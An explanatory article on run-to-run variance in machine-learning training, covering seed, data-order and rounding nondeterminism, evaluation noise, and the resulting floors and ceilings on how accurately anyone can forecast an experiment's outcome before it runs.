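# Run-to-run variance and random-seed sensitivity as a limit on predicting training outcomes

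## Training runs, random seeds and what a forecast of an experiment has to predict

Run-to-run variance is the spread in results when the same machine-learning model is trained several times in the same way. The finished models differ because each run has different starting values, a different order of training data and small rounding differences in the hardware. This limits how well anyone can predict the result of a training experiment, because part of it depends on chance.

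Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, trained a language model to reason in Greek three times, with the same data, settings and number of steps. They changed only the random seed, the number that starts a computer's random-number generator. On a test of 1,000 Greek questions, the three models scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4 out of 100. Someone who had trained only the second model would have thought the method much less effective.

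### What happens in a training run

A language model is a large mathematical function with adjustable numbers called weights. It takes in text cut into tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives a probability to every token that could come next. The weights start at random values, so the first predictions are useless. Training repeats one step many times. The program takes a batch of text, has the model predict each next token in it, and measures the error. It then computes the gradient, which shows the direction to change each weight to reduce the error, and moves all the weights a little that way. From time to time it saves a copy of the weights, called a checkpoint, which researchers can test or use to restart after a crash.

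Few laboratories will pay to repeat a large training run just to measure how much the result varies. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, describe a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. The larger model has 32 billion weights, and the first stage of its training covered 5.5 trillion tokens in batches of about 8 million, or well over 600,000 steps. From the start of training to the evaluation of the finished reasoning model took about 56 days on 1,024 Nvidia H100 chips, which comes to $2.75 million at $2 per chip-hour.

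Those 56 days included several kinds of training. Pretraining starts from random weights and uses a very large, broad collection of text. Fine-tuning continues from the pretrained weights on a much smaller set of examples chosen for a purpose, such as answering questions in Greek. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a practitioner's handbook, sorts the work after pretraining by what the model learns from. In supervised fine-tuning, the model imitates example answers. In preference tuning, it moves toward answers that a learned measure of quality would score highly. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, it writes its own answers and a program checks them, for instance by running a unit test on code or comparing a number with the known solution.

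Reinforcement learning differs from the other training stages because the model produces much of its own training data during the run. In pretraining, the text exists before the run begins. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026), a study of the energy that went into Olmo 3, splits reinforcement learning into a generator, which samples answers from the current model, and a trainer, which uses the scored answers to update the weights. Generation takes most of the time and energy. This loop matters for variance because a lucky answer early in the run can change the model that generates all the later ones.

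From here on, a "recipe" means everything the experimenter chooses on purpose, including the network's architecture, the data, the length of training, and hyperparameters such as the batch size or the learning rate (how far the weights move at each step). A "run" is one execution of a recipe and produces one trained model. The Greek experiment consisted of three runs of one recipe.

### Loss, benchmark scores and standard deviation

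Researchers mostly judge a run by its validation loss or by its benchmark scores. Validation loss is the average prediction error on held-out text, meaning text that the model did not train on. For each token, one takes the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next, and then the negative natural logarithm of that probability. A probability of one half costs 0.69 nats, the unit for natural logarithms, and a probability of one in twenty costs 3.0. Averaged over N tokens:

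loss in nats per token = −(1/N) × Σ ln p(token | all earlier tokens)

Losses per token are hard to compare across models that cut text into tokens of different lengths, so many researchers convert to bits per byte (BPB), where a byte is about one letter of English. *Byte Language Models* (2026) gives the conversion, which comes to this:

BPB = loss in nats per token ÷ (ln 2 × average bytes per token)

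A contest that OpenAI opened in March 2026 illustrates the conversion. Entrants had ten minutes on eight H100 chips to train the best language model they could, and the model and its training code had to fit into 16 megabytes. *Parameter Golf* (Paudel and Sheshappanavar, 2026) reports that the verified record fell from 1.2244 to 1.058 bits per byte (BPB) in six weeks. The starting model used a vocabulary of 1,024 tokens, averaging about 2.4 bytes each, so its 1.2244 BPB equals roughly 2.04 nats per token. Many later entries used 8,192 tokens averaging 3.7 bytes, and at that length 1.058 BPB equals about 2.71 nats per token. The better model can therefore have the higher loss per token, because each of its tokens covers more text. Individual techniques rarely improved the score by more than 1 percent, or about 0.01 BPB, and with gains that small it matters a good deal how much the score varies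 between runs of the same code.

BPB is also flawed, because it can favor some tokenizers regardless of what a model has learned. In *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them*, Schaeffer and Koyejo (2026) scored untrained models that give every token the same probability. On English web text, those with a vocabulary near 24,000 tokens got the best BPB. Repeated runs of one recipe share a tokenizer, so this bias cancels out in comparisons between them.

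A benchmark score is usually the share of a fixed set of questions that a model answers correctly, and it may not follow the loss closely. When Schaeffer and Koyejo compared 85 trained models that differed in their tokenizers, the strongest correlation between bits per byte (BPB), a form of loss, and score on any of four benchmarks was −0.30, which accounts for less than a tenth of the variation in scores. Small models also tend to score no better than guessing on hard benchmarks, so Ettinger and colleagues judged their small experiments by the BPB of the correct answers. A forecaster therefore has to specify which of these measures they are predicting.

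The usual measure of spread is the standard deviation, written σ for repeated runs of one recipe. The three Greek models have a mean score of 73.8, and their individual scores are 2.4 above, 5.1 below and 2.6 above it. Squaring these distances, adding them, dividing by one less than the number of runs and taking the square root gives 4.4 points. Three runs give only a rough estimate of σ, and most published experiments have fewer.

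### What differs between two runs of one recipe

Two runs differ most obviously in their initial weights, which are set at random before pretraining. They also differ in data order, because the program shuffles the training examples. The runs therefore put different texts into their batches and take different gradient steps, and since each step begins where the last one ended, an early difference carries forward. Some recipes add dropout, which switches off a random selection of the network's units at each step to keep the network from relying too heavily on a few of them. Reinforcement learning adds the randomness of the sampled answers.

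A computer's random number generator always produces the same sequence from the same seed, so in principle a researcher can repeat every one of these draws exactly. But a seed controls only the draws that a programmer has connected to it. In *Late-Layer Fusion is Enough* (2026), a study of models that read images and text, the seed controlled the initial weights and the dropout but not the shuffling of the data. All the runs saw the examples in the same order, so the reported spread leaves out any variation that different orders would have added.

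What a seed can change also depends on the stage of training, so "variance over seeds" can mean quite different things in two papers. The speech models in *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026) all started from the same already trained weights, so the seed could affect only data order and dropout. The researchers then retrained four of them without dropout to see how much spread remained. In the reinforcement-learning runs of *Fine-tuning Multi-modal LLMs with ART* (2026), the seed changed only the order of the prompts and the model's sampled answers. For the Greek models, the seed set the data order and the starting values of the adapters, a small group of added weights.

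Some of the variation between runs doesn't come from the seed. Computers store most numbers to a limited number of digits and round after each operation, so the order of a sum can change its result. On a machine that keeps three digits, adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100, and adding 0.4 again still gives 100. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, which brings the total to 101. A training run adds up enormous numbers of values in parallel across many chips, and the order can vary from one execution to the next. The resulting differences between runs that share a seed are called nondeterminism.

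*MLPerf Training Benchmark* (Mattson, Cheng and colleagues, 2019), which introduced a standard test of how fast hardware can train models, listed initial weights, data order and floating-point addition among the causes of run-to-run variation. Its runs of a Go-playing program differed considerably even with the seed fixed. *The FID Lottery* (2026) isolated the effect of the order of arithmetic, which changes rounding, in image generators. It used 24 retrainings that shared every random draw and differed only in that order. Most of the overall spread came from the intended random draws rather than from rounding.

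### Three spreads that are easy to confuse

The 7.7-point difference between the best and worst Greek models is variation between runs. Scores also vary in two other ways that look similar, and papers sometimes report one kind of variation where a reader expects another.

Even within a single training run, a model's benchmark score fluctuates from checkpoint to checkpoint, including near the end, when the model is hardly improving. In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) looked at the final 30 checkpoints of models with a billion weights and found a range of 1.7 percentage points on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions. Choosing a different checkpoint to publish can therefore change the score by more than many claimed improvements.

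The spread among a run's last checkpoints takes almost no extra compute to measure, since the checkpoints already exist. To test whether it could substitute for the spread between separate runs, Heineman and colleagues trained ten models that differed only in their initial weights and ten that differed only in data order. Benchmarks with more variation between a run's last checkpoints also tended to have more variation between runs. Across benchmarks, checkpoint noise accounted for 82 percent of the variation in initial-weight noise and 86 percent of the variation in data-order noise. Checkpoint noise is therefore a good guide to which benchmarks are noisy, but a weaker guide to σ itself, because neighboring checkpoints share nearly all of their training history. If a run went wrong early, its last 30 checkpoints may all have similarly low scores.

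The other spread, evaluation noise, is the difference in scores when the same finished model is tested more than once. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, divides this noise by source. Prediction noise arises because models usually pick their words partly at random, so the same model may solve a problem on one attempt and fail it on the next. In *Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation* (2026), one unchanged checkpoint scored 32.5, 33.5 and 34.0 on the 30 problems of a mathematics competition under three sampling seeds, even though each score was an average over 32 attempts per problem.

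Data noise comes from the choice of questions. Another equally good set would have given a different score, and retesting on the same questions cannot show how different. The standard error estimates the size of this noise. For a model that answers a share p of N questions correctly, it is √(p(1−p)/N). Wang calculates a standard error of about 4 points for a model that solves half of the 164 programming problems in the benchmark HumanEval.

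Kirouane and Petrocheilos report this question-sampling error as ±3.4 points for the Greek test. It cannot explain the gap between their three models, because all three answered the same questions. Prediction noise cannot explain the gap either, because each model always chose its most likely token, so training is the remaining source.

A single published score is usually subject to all of these sources of variation, because it comes from one run, one checkpoint, one set of questions and often one sampling of the answers. More attempts per question reduce prediction noise and more questions reduce data noise, but neither shows what a second training run would have produced.

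### Why anyone wants to forecast an experiment

Until recently, a shortage of good ideas and of time to program them often limited machine-learning research. AI agents, which are language models that write code and operate software on their own, have made both less scarce. In March 2026, Karpathy (2026) published a small program in which an agent edits the training code of a language model, trains the model for five minutes, checks the score, keeps or discards the change, and starts again. A person can leave it running overnight and read the log in the morning.

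Most experiments take much longer than five minutes. In *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) assembled 2,653 experiments that had used 171,862 hours of H100 time in total, or about 65 hours each. Those on reinforcement learning for programming averaged about 400 hours. Agents can easily write down plausible changes to a recipe, and Wang and colleagues start from the observation that agents now propose experiments faster than anyone can run them. *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (2026) raises the same concern about science in general. It cites OpenAI's report of a record number of experiments per active experimenter, though it acknowledges that more computing power may explain part of the rise.

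If the budget can't cover every planned experiment, researchers have to choose which ones to run. *TasteVal* (2026), a test of how well AI systems choose experiments, points out that a researcher who can predict a result accurately need not run that experiment, and can save the computing time for experiments whose results are in doubt. An accurate forecast would also save the wait for a result, which takes weeks for a model like Olmo 3. *rTaste* (2026) tests this forecasting skill directly. Agents read a recent paper and propose five small follow-up experiments. Before any of them runs, the agents forecast whether each will reach a threshold set in advance.

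Wang and colleagues treat the outcome of an experiment as a draw from a probability distribution that depends on the research setting and the proposed change, and they ask the forecaster to predict the median gain. Someone choosing between two recipes mostly wants to know the effect, which is the difference between the recipes' average outcomes over many runs. An agent that trains each version once and keeps the higher-scoring one measures the effect plus random variation from both runs.

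Kirouane and Petrocheilos made the same deliberate choices in all three of their runs, but the results were 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. A forecaster who knew all of those choices and nothing else would have had to predict the same number for each run. How much of an experiment's outcome is determined by what people can know before the run starts?

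## The error that no forecast made before the run can remove

How much of a result is due to chance depends on what the forecaster knows. Let Y be the result of a run that has not started, such as its benchmark score. Let I be everything the forecaster knows at that point, and let f be their prediction of Y. For the Greek models, that knowledge would include the data, the settings and the number of steps. The same I can lead to different results, so Y has a probability distribution given I. Its mean, m = E[Y | I], is the average result given I. Its variance, Var(Y | I), is the average squared distance of the results from m.

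### Two parts of the squared error

Forecasters are often graded by squared error, (Y − f)², which *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (2009) describes as the most popular measure in academia. A forecast can miss because the result lands away from m, or because f itself is away from m. Adding and subtracting m separates the two:

Y − f = (Y − m) + (m − f)

(Y − f)² = (Y − m)² + (m − f)² + 2(Y − m)(m − f)

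Now average over all the results that could follow from I. The forecaster chose f using only I, so m − f stays constant in this average. The distance Y − m averages to zero, because m is the mean of Y. The last term therefore drops out:

E[(Y − f)² | I] = Var(Y | I) + (m − f)²

The forecast f appears only in (m − f)². A perfect forecaster predicts m, which makes that term zero, but still has an expected squared error of Var(Y | I), the noise floor. For someone who knows the whole recipe but nothing about the random draws, the floor equals σ². A forecast can match one run's result exactly by luck, but the luck averages out over many runs.

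Suppose the three Greek scores were the only possible results and equally likely. Their mean is 73.8, and predicting it gives an expected squared error of 12.8. (This is lower than the square of the earlier σ of 4.4 because the three scores are treated here as the whole distribution, not a sample.) Predicting 70 raises the error to 27.0, which is 12.8 plus 14.2 for missing the mean. No other prediction has a lower expected squared error than 73.8, even though none of the three models scored within two points of it.

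### How the floor depends on what the forecaster knows

Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2023), in *The origins of unpredictability in life trajectory prediction tasks*, used this split to ask why school grades are hard to predict. In an earlier competition, hundreds of researchers had tried to predict teenagers' grades at age 15 from 12,942 survey answers collected up to age nine. The best entry explained 19 percent of the variation. Lundberg and colleagues then interviewed 40 of the families. One boy had a predicted grade average of 3.15 but reported 1.75. He had attended online school that term from the basement, where he often played video games. This happened years after the last survey answer, so no algorithm could have found it in the data.

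Lundberg and colleagues call Var(Y | I) "irreducible error" and (m − f)² "learning error". A better algorithm or data on more children reduces only the learning error. The irreducible error changes only if the task changes, for instance if the forecaster gets new facts about each child. Similarly, someone who studies a thousand earlier experiments may estimate m much better, but those experiments contain no information about the random draws in the next training run.

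New facts about the run itself can lower the floor. Suppose an early sign in training showed whether a Greek run was going to be the weak one. A forecaster who waited for it would predict 68.7 for the weak run and 76.3 for the others, and the expected squared error would fall from 12.8 to less than 0.01. But that would no longer be a forecast made before the run. In general, for any extra fact J:

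average Var(Y | I) = average Var(Y | I, J) + average variance of E[Y | I, J] given I

J lowers the error floor by exactly the variance it adds to the best forecast. This follows from the law of total variance, which Wang also uses to separate data noise from prediction noise in benchmark scores.

Leaving information out can raise the floor on forecast error. *Forecastability as an Information-Theoretic Limit on Prediction* (Catt, 2026) shows that no summary of a forecaster's information can support better forecasts than the full information. A forecaster who reads one paragraph about a recipe therefore faces, on average, at least as high a floor as one who reads the training code. The floor can be higher because many recipes with different average results could fit the same paragraph.

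An experimenter can estimate σ² directly by repeating a training recipe with new seeds. Lundberg and colleagues could not rerun a child's life, so they had to treat the best competition entry as an approximation of the best possible forecast.

### Floors for other scores

Absolute error, |Y − f|, is easier to read because it has the same units as the result. The best forecast under this score is the median of Y given I, the value with half of the results on each side. *Direction Augmentation in the Evaluation of Armed Conflict Predictions* (2023) explains that a forecaster has to know the scoring rule to know which number to report. In the Greek example, predicting the median of 76.2 gives an expected absolute error of 2.6 points, against 3.4 for the mean. Under squared error, the median does worse, with an expected error of 18.8 against 12.8 for the mean. Wang and colleagues ask for the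 median gain and grade the answers by absolute error, so their score matches their question.

If the results follow a normal distribution, the mean and the median are equal, and the average distance from that value is σ × √(2/π), or about 0.80σ, where σ is the standard deviation. With σ at 4.4 points, even a forecaster who predicted the mean exactly would miss by 3.5 points on average.

Someone choosing between recipes A and B may only want to know which will score higher in one run of each. Call the effect Δ, and assume that both recipes have normal noise with the same σ. The variances of two independent runs add up, so the difference between their scores has mean Δ and variance 2σ², as *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) notes in deriving thresholds for such comparisons. The best a forecaster can do is always pick the recipe with the higher average. That pick is right with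 probability

P(better recipe wins) = Φ(Δ / (σ√2))

Here Φ(x) is the probability that a normally distributed quantity falls below the point x standard deviations above its mean.

| Effect between the recipes | Best possible accuracy on two single runs |
|---|---|
| 0.1σ | 53% |
| 0.5σ | 64% |
| σ | 76% |
| 2σ | 92% |
| 3σ | 98% |

*Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) proposed using this kind of probability as a test, under which A counts as better than B only if it wins often enough across random fluctuations. The same probability makes a forecaster's accuracy hard to judge without knowing how large the effects are. If half the pairs in a test differ by 2σ and half by 0.1σ, a perfect forecaster gets about 72 percent right, so a score of 70 percent would be close to the limit.

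Other forecasts are about yes-or-no outcomes. *Attention at Absolute Zero* (2026) lists 213 forecasts about training runs, most with odds written down in advance. Two forecasters gave 70 and 60 percent odds that a network for 30 tasks would average at least 97.04 over three seeds. It averaged 96.55, so the outcome was no. The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 for yes and 0 for no. Lower scores are better, and these two forecasts score 0.49 and 0.36.

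If the true probability given I is p, the variance of the outcome is p(1−p). The earlier derivation then gives the split in *Brier-UDAM for Paired Prediction-Rule Comparisons* (2026):

expected Brier score = p(1−p) + (f − p)²

If a run has a 70 percent chance of passing the threshold (p = 0.7), no forecast made before the run can have an expected Brier score below 0.21. Forecasts of 90 percent and 50 percent both have an expected score of 0.25. This floor is highest, at 0.25, when p is 0.5, and falls to 0.09 when p is 0.9. The choice of threshold therefore strongly affects how good the forecasts look. If a recipe's average result is exactly on the threshold and the noise is normally distributed, a single run has a 50 percent chance of passing. If the average is one standard deviation above the threshold, the run passes 84 percent of the time and the floor is 0.13.

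Catt splits the logarithmic score in the same way. This score applies the formula behind validation loss to a forecaster's probabilities. The floor is the entropy of Y given I. For a yes-or-no outcome with probability p, that is −p ln p − (1−p) ln(1−p), or 0.61 nats when p is 0.7.

### One future run or the recipe's average

These floors apply to predictions of a single future run. The recipe's average over many runs, μ, does not depend on the seed, so someone who understood training well enough could in principle predict it exactly. An experimenter can also measure μ as precisely as the budget allows, because the average of n independent runs has a standard error of σ/√n. With σ at 4.4 points, the standard error is 2.2 points for four runs and 1.1 for sixteen, so halving it takes four times as many runs.

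A single run can be a very poor estimate of μ. *A Tale of Two Variances* (2026) examined neural networks that output an uncertainty estimate with each prediction. At the training-set size where one method varied most, only 14.0 percent of single runs came within 10 percent of the average over repeated runs. Such large variation appeared mainly at particular sizes, so a σ measured at one size may not hold at another.

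Forecasters don't always distinguish between the two targets. *Attention at Absolute Zero* contains some forecasts about averages of three seeds and others about each of two new seeds. An average of three runs is still noisy, though its floor for squared error is a third of the floor for one run. A forecaster who predicted exactly the median gain that Wang and colleagues ask for could still miss the measured gain if it came from one run.

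If researchers know σ, the standard deviation between runs of the same recipe, they can subtract the noise from a forecaster's measured error. The expected squared error of a forecast f against an average of n runs is (f − μ)² + σ²/n, where μ is the recipe's true average. Suppose σ is 2 points and a forecaster's mean squared error against single runs is 5. Noise accounts for 4 of that, and the remaining 1 is the forecaster's own error. The forecasts typically miss single runs by about 2.2 points but miss the recipes' averages by only about 1 point.

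### Separating seed noise from evaluation noise

The σ that an experimenter measures by testing each finished model once includes evaluation noise as well as real differences between the models. With S runs and K evaluations of each, the variance of the average score is

Var(average score) = σ²_seed / S + σ²_eval / (S × K)

Here σ²_seed is the variance of the models' true scores and σ²_eval is the variance of repeated evaluations of one model. Evaluating each model more times shrinks only the evaluation term, while training more models shrinks both. Both variances add to the error in forecasting a single measured score, since nobody knows the sampled answers in advance either.

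Reveron-Fonseca (2026), in *Memory or a Clock?*, estimated these terms for small agents that learned by reinforcement learning to find a red ball on a grid. The experiment used 30 seeds for each of two networks, one with memory and one without. Every finished agent then played the same 64 test maps three more times. Since some seeds may do especially well on some maps, the formula needs one more term. With M maps it becomes

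Var(average score) = σ²_seed / S + σ²_seed×map / (S × M) + σ²_eval / (S × M × K)

For the network without memory, the three variances were 0.0032, 0.0184 and 0.1313, with success counted as 1 and failure as 0. One run tested once on each of 64 maps therefore has a variance of 0.0032 + 0.0184/64 + 0.1313/64, or about 0.0055, which gives a standard deviation of 7.4 percentage points. The last term is evaluation noise and makes up 37 percent of the variance. Unlimited testing on the same maps would reduce the standard deviation only to 5.9 points. For the network with memory, evaluation noise made up 16 percent of the variance.

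The balance can be very different for another measure of the same runs. Reveron-Fonseca also recorded a yes-or-no verdict on whether each agent had acquired the task, and evaluation noise accounted for 76 percent of the variance in that verdict. Replaying the saved agents with memory changed the verdict for 8 of 30. Claims about new maps require another term, σ²_map / M, because some maps are harder for every agent. That term cancels when two recipes are compared on the same maps.

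The choice of test questions also adds error to language models' scores. In the Greek experiment, Kirouane and Petrocheilos found that the variation from training was roughly twice as large as this error.

### The noise ceiling

Many studies grade forecasters by correlation. The forecaster predicts the results of many recipes, and the correlation measures how closely the predictions follow the results, with 1 for a perfect match. Noise limits this number too. Write each measured result as the recipe's true average t plus noise e, and define the reliability R as the share of the variation in results that comes from t:

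R = Var(t) / (Var(t) + Var(e))

A forecast made before the run has no connection with e, so the noise adds nothing to the covariance between forecasts and results. It does widen the spread of the results, and a correlation divides by that spread. It follows that

corr(f, result) = corr(f, t) × √R

A perfect forecaster has a correlation of 1 with t and therefore √R with the results, a limit called the noise ceiling. Lage-Castellanos, Valente and colleagues (2019), in *Methods for computing the maximum performance of computational models of fMRI responses*, derived the same square root for models that predict brain scans. The ceiling limits the expected correlation, so a forecast may exceed it by chance in a small sample.

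Nobody observes t, so researchers estimate R from repeated runs. They split the runs into two halves, average the results within each half, and correlate the two sets of averages. Call this correlation r. Each half has only half the runs and so twice the noise variance of the full average. If V is the noise variance of the full average, then r = Var(t) / (Var(t) + 2V), while the wanted reliability is R = Var(t) / (Var(t) + V). Eliminating V gives the Spearman–Brown correction:

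R = 2r / (1 + r)

Suppose every recipe is run four times, and the average of two runs correlates at 0.6 across recipes with the average of the other two. The reliability R of the four-run averages is then 0.75, and no forecast can be expected to correlate above 0.87 with them. For single runs, the reliability is only 0.43 and the ceiling is 0.65. A forecast that correlates at 0.5 with the four-run averages explains a third of the variance that any forecast could explain (0.5² / 0.75).

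Duan (2026), in *What Will Post-Training Fix?*, applied this method to language models to study which mathematics problems a model would improve on with further training. The ceiling for the average over runs was about 0.9. The runs came from different groups that used different algorithms and data, so the "noise" includes differences between recipes as well as seeds.

When both variables in a correlation are noisy, the observed correlation is the true one multiplied by the square root of each variable's reliability. *Accounting for Experimental Noise Reveals That mRNA Levels, Amplified by Post-Transcriptional Processes* corrects for this effect in yeast measurements. *The Illusion of Robustness* (2026) uses the same reasoning to compare which questions irrelevant text disrupts in different language models. On one benchmark, every model's reliability was at least 0.75, so a true correlation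 of 0.30 between two models would have appeared as at least 0.22. The observed correlations were near zero, which noise alone could not explain.

Published ceilings are hard to compare for two reasons. First, Lage-Castellanos and colleagues also describe a split-half estimate that stops at 2r / (1 + r) without taking the square root, so two authors could report ceilings of 0.75 and 0.87 from the same data. Second, the ceiling depends on which recipes are in the test. If σ is 1 point and the recipes' averages have a standard deviation of 2 points, the ceiling for single runs is 0.89. If the averages have a standard deviation of only half a point, the ceiling drops to 0.45, even though σ hasn't changed.

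### Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty

Statisticians call uncertainty aleatoric if it comes from chance and epistemic if it comes from missing knowledge. The simplest usage here is to call Var(Y | I) aleatoric and (m − f)² epistemic. Uncertainty about a recipe's average is then epistemic, because enough runs would remove it. Evaluation noise is aleatoric for someone forecasting a measured score, even though the experimenter can later reduce it with more testing.

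Yan and Rahal (2024), in *On the Unknowable Limits to Prediction*, object to treating the whole floor as chance. They argue that an error is "irreducible" only relative to a set of information, and that better measurements may later make a seemingly unpredictable outcome predictable. They reserve "aleatoric" for the randomness that would remain even with perfect measurements of everything relevant. By that standard, Var(Y | I) can include a good deal of epistemic uncertainty.

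Their objection applies especially to training runs. Reveron-Fonseca repeated six runs with their original seeds and got the same final weights, bit for bit. To someone who knows only the recipe, the variation in results between those seeds is chance. Yet anyone could have read the seed before the run began, though they might not have been able to work out what it would lead to.

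## Where the variation comes from, and whether knowing the seed would remove it

Knowing the seed helps a forecaster only if they can work out how the random draws will affect the finished model. The initial weights are drawn once, while data order, dropout and data augmentation, such as randomly flipping or cropping an image model's training pictures, add randomness at every step. Some recipes that store numbers with very few digits also use stochastic rounding, which rounds each number up or down at random, favoring the nearer value.

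Even the data order can come from several separate draws. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model with 1.6 billion weights that the company Gensyn trained so that outsiders can check every step. One random-number generator picks the source of the next document, such as web pages or code, another shuffles the files from each source, and a third shuffles the documents in each file. In ordinary training software, the order also depends on how many chips share the work, so moving a run to a larger cluster can change the batches even if the seed stays the same. Gensyn had to write its own data loader to prevent this.

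### Why the order of addition varies

The seed does not control rounding differences. They occur even in the common 32-bit number format, which keeps about seven significant digits, because the result of a sum can depend on the order of addition. *DASH* (Qiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses the numbers 100,000,000, 0.000001 and −100,000,000 to explain why identical training runs diverge. Around 100 million, the values that the format can hold are 8 apart, so adding 0.000001 to 100,000,000 gives 100,000,000 again, and adding −100,000,000 then gives 0. If the machine adds the two large numbers first, they cancel, and adding the small one gives the correct answer, 0.000001.

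A graphics chip (GPU) has about a hundred or more processors working at once. Many of them compute parts of the same sum, for instance when calculating the gradient of attention, the operation that relates each token to the others. In the fastest software, each processor adds its part to a shared total as soon as it finishes. The processors' timing varies slightly, so the order of addition changes between executions. Qiang and colleagues repeated one such gradient calculation ten times on identical inputs. With the type of attention that most language models use, the largest discrepancy averaged about 0.0005. When they forced the processors to add in a fixed order, the discrepancy was exactly zero.

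The order of operations also changes when a model is split across a different number of GPUs, and *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2025) traces some of the nondeterminism to this. As a result, the generator and the trainer in reinforcement learning can give different probabilities to the same tokens. The trainer then learns from answers that, in effect, a slightly different model wrote.

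Results also vary with the kind of chip. Donaghy and colleagues point out that some hardware computes a × b + c in one instruction and rounds once, while other hardware rounds after multiplying and again after adding. Some chips replace numbers very close to zero with zero. The same seed also produces different random numbers on a CPU, an Nvidia GPU and an Apple GPU, because each has its own generator. A seed therefore fixes the random draws only for a particular combination of hardware and software.

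### How a tiny difference grows

Training can amplify rounding errors rather than average them out. In *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, Summers and Dinneen (2021) trained a small image classifier twice on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures in ten classes, with every source of randomness fixed. In the second run they changed one initial weight by a single bit, the smallest change the number format allows (for example, from −0.0066514308 to −0.0066514313). The two models' accuracies differed by 0.18 percentage points after one pass through the data, 2.33 points after two passes, and 10.42 points after three. By the end of training, at 500 passes, the gap had shrunk to about 0.1 points.

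The difference grows because one changed weight slightly alters the model's outputs, which alters the gradients for the other weights. After the next step, many weights differ.

Summers and Dinneen then trained 100 models for each source of variation, holding the other sources fixed. They used cuDNN, Nvidia's library of neural-network operations, for the arithmetic.

| What differed between the runs | Standard deviation of accuracy (points) |
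|---|---|
| Initial weights | 0.23 |
| Data order | 0.25 |
| Data augmentation | 0.23 |
| Order of arithmetic | 0.22 |
| Everything except initial weights | 0.22 |
| Everything | 0.26 |
| One bit of one initial weight | 0.21 |

Changing one bit at the start of training produced a standard deviation about four fifths as large as all the sources of variation produced together. Pairs of models that began one bit apart disagreed on 10.6 percent of the test pictures, compared with 10.7 percent for pairs that shared only the training recipe. A small language model gave a similar result. Linear models, which have no hidden layers, didn't amplify the change, and all their test predictions stayed the same, but adding one hidden layer brought the variation back.

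In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) asked when in training this sensitivity occurs. They trained an image classifier to a chosen point, copied it, and changed the copy's weights slightly. Then they trained both on identical batches with deterministic arithmetic, so that only the initial change could make them diverge. Some changes were in the direction of an extra training step on a random batch, and others were in random directions. The smallest changed only one weight.

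They compared the finished networks in several ways. The simplest was the distance between the two sets of weights. Another was the loss barrier, which tests whether the networks have arrived at the same solution. If θ and θ′ are the two sets of weights and L is the training loss, then

barrier = largest value over α between 0 and 1 of [L(αθ + (1−α)θ′) − αL(θ) − (1−α)L(θ′)]

Kwok and colleagues measured the loss barrier between two networks by blending their weights in every proportion and checking how much worse the blend performed than the original networks. A barrier near zero means both networks are in the same low region of the loss, called a basin. Two networks can also compute the same thing with their units in a different order, so they recalculated the barrier after matching up the units. They also compared the activity of a late layer in both networks on the same pictures.

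Kwok and colleagues found that changing a single weight at the start of training was enough to send the networks into different basins. Matching up the units didn't lower the barriers, which suggests that the networks had learned different functions. The same small changes had much less effect when made only 0.5 percent of the way through training. At the halfway point, only a change about a tenth the size of the initial weights produced any barrier. A wider, shallower network and a slower increase in the learning rate made training more stable, but even together they didn't remove the sensitivity at the start.

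This early phase is only loosely comparable to chaos, though researchers often call it chaotic. Small differences grow exponentially in the simple mathematical model that Kwok and colleagues tested, but neither the distance nor the barrier grew exponentially in their networks. The size of the original change also had almost no effect on how the two networks separated over training.

An earlier experiment by Summers and Dinneen seems to conflict with this. They trained models identically for 50 of the 500 passes and only then let the random draws differ, and the final accuracies varied nearly as much as before. However, Kwok and colleagues made one small change and then kept everything identical, while Summers and Dinneen let new randomness in at every later step. The two experiments also measured different things. Networks in the same basin can give different answers on individual pictures,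 so their accuracies can still vary. It is therefore risky to assume that a run's score is settled once the early phase is over.

Fine-tuning is usually much more stable than training from scratch. But Kwok and colleagues found that, for some language tasks, models with the longest pretraining were more sensitive to small changes during fine-tuning than models with less pretraining.

### Why the parts add up to more than the whole

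Summers and Dinneen measured a combined standard deviation of 0.26 points. If each source of randomness added its own independent error to the score, the variances would add, and the four single sources in the table would give a combined standard deviation of 0.47 points.

Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, found the same pattern in language models. They trained models with 300 million weights on 200 million tokens, five times for each condition. The standard deviation of the validation loss was 0.0076 when only the initial weights varied, 0.0072 when only the data order varied, and 0.0082 when both did. If the two sources of variation had contributed independently, varying both would have given 0.0105.

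The reason is that an order of the data can be lucky with one set of initial weights and unlucky with another. Let V_w be the variance due to the initial weights on average over all data orders, V_d the variance due to the data order on average over all initial weights, and V_wd the variance due to particular combinations. Then

both vary: V_w + V_d + V_wd

only initial weights vary: V_w + V_wd

only data order varies: V_d + V_wd

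Adding the variance from changing only the initial weights to the variance from changing only the data order counts V_wd, the variance due to particular combinations of the two, twice. In Kim and colleagues' numbers, V_wd accounts for about 63 percent of the total variance, initial weights for 23 percent and data order for 14 percent. These shares are very rough because each standard deviation comes from only five runs, which leaves it uncertain by about 35 percent. Summers and Dinneen's evidence is much stronger because they used 100 runs per condition.

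Because training amplifies small disturbances, a single source of variation is enough to produce nearly the full spread in results. Further disturbances change the path a run takes, but they don't widen the spread much.

Not every experiment fits this account. Thomas's blog post *Writing an LLM from scratch, part 32i* reports losses for a language model with 163 million weights. Their standard deviation was 0.019 when all the random draws varied, 0.009 when only the initial weights varied, and 0.006 when the initial weights stayed the same. The two smaller figures add up to less than 0.019, though three runs per condition are too few to rule out chance. The image generators in *The FID Lottery* don't fit the account either, since rounding caused only a minor part of their spread.

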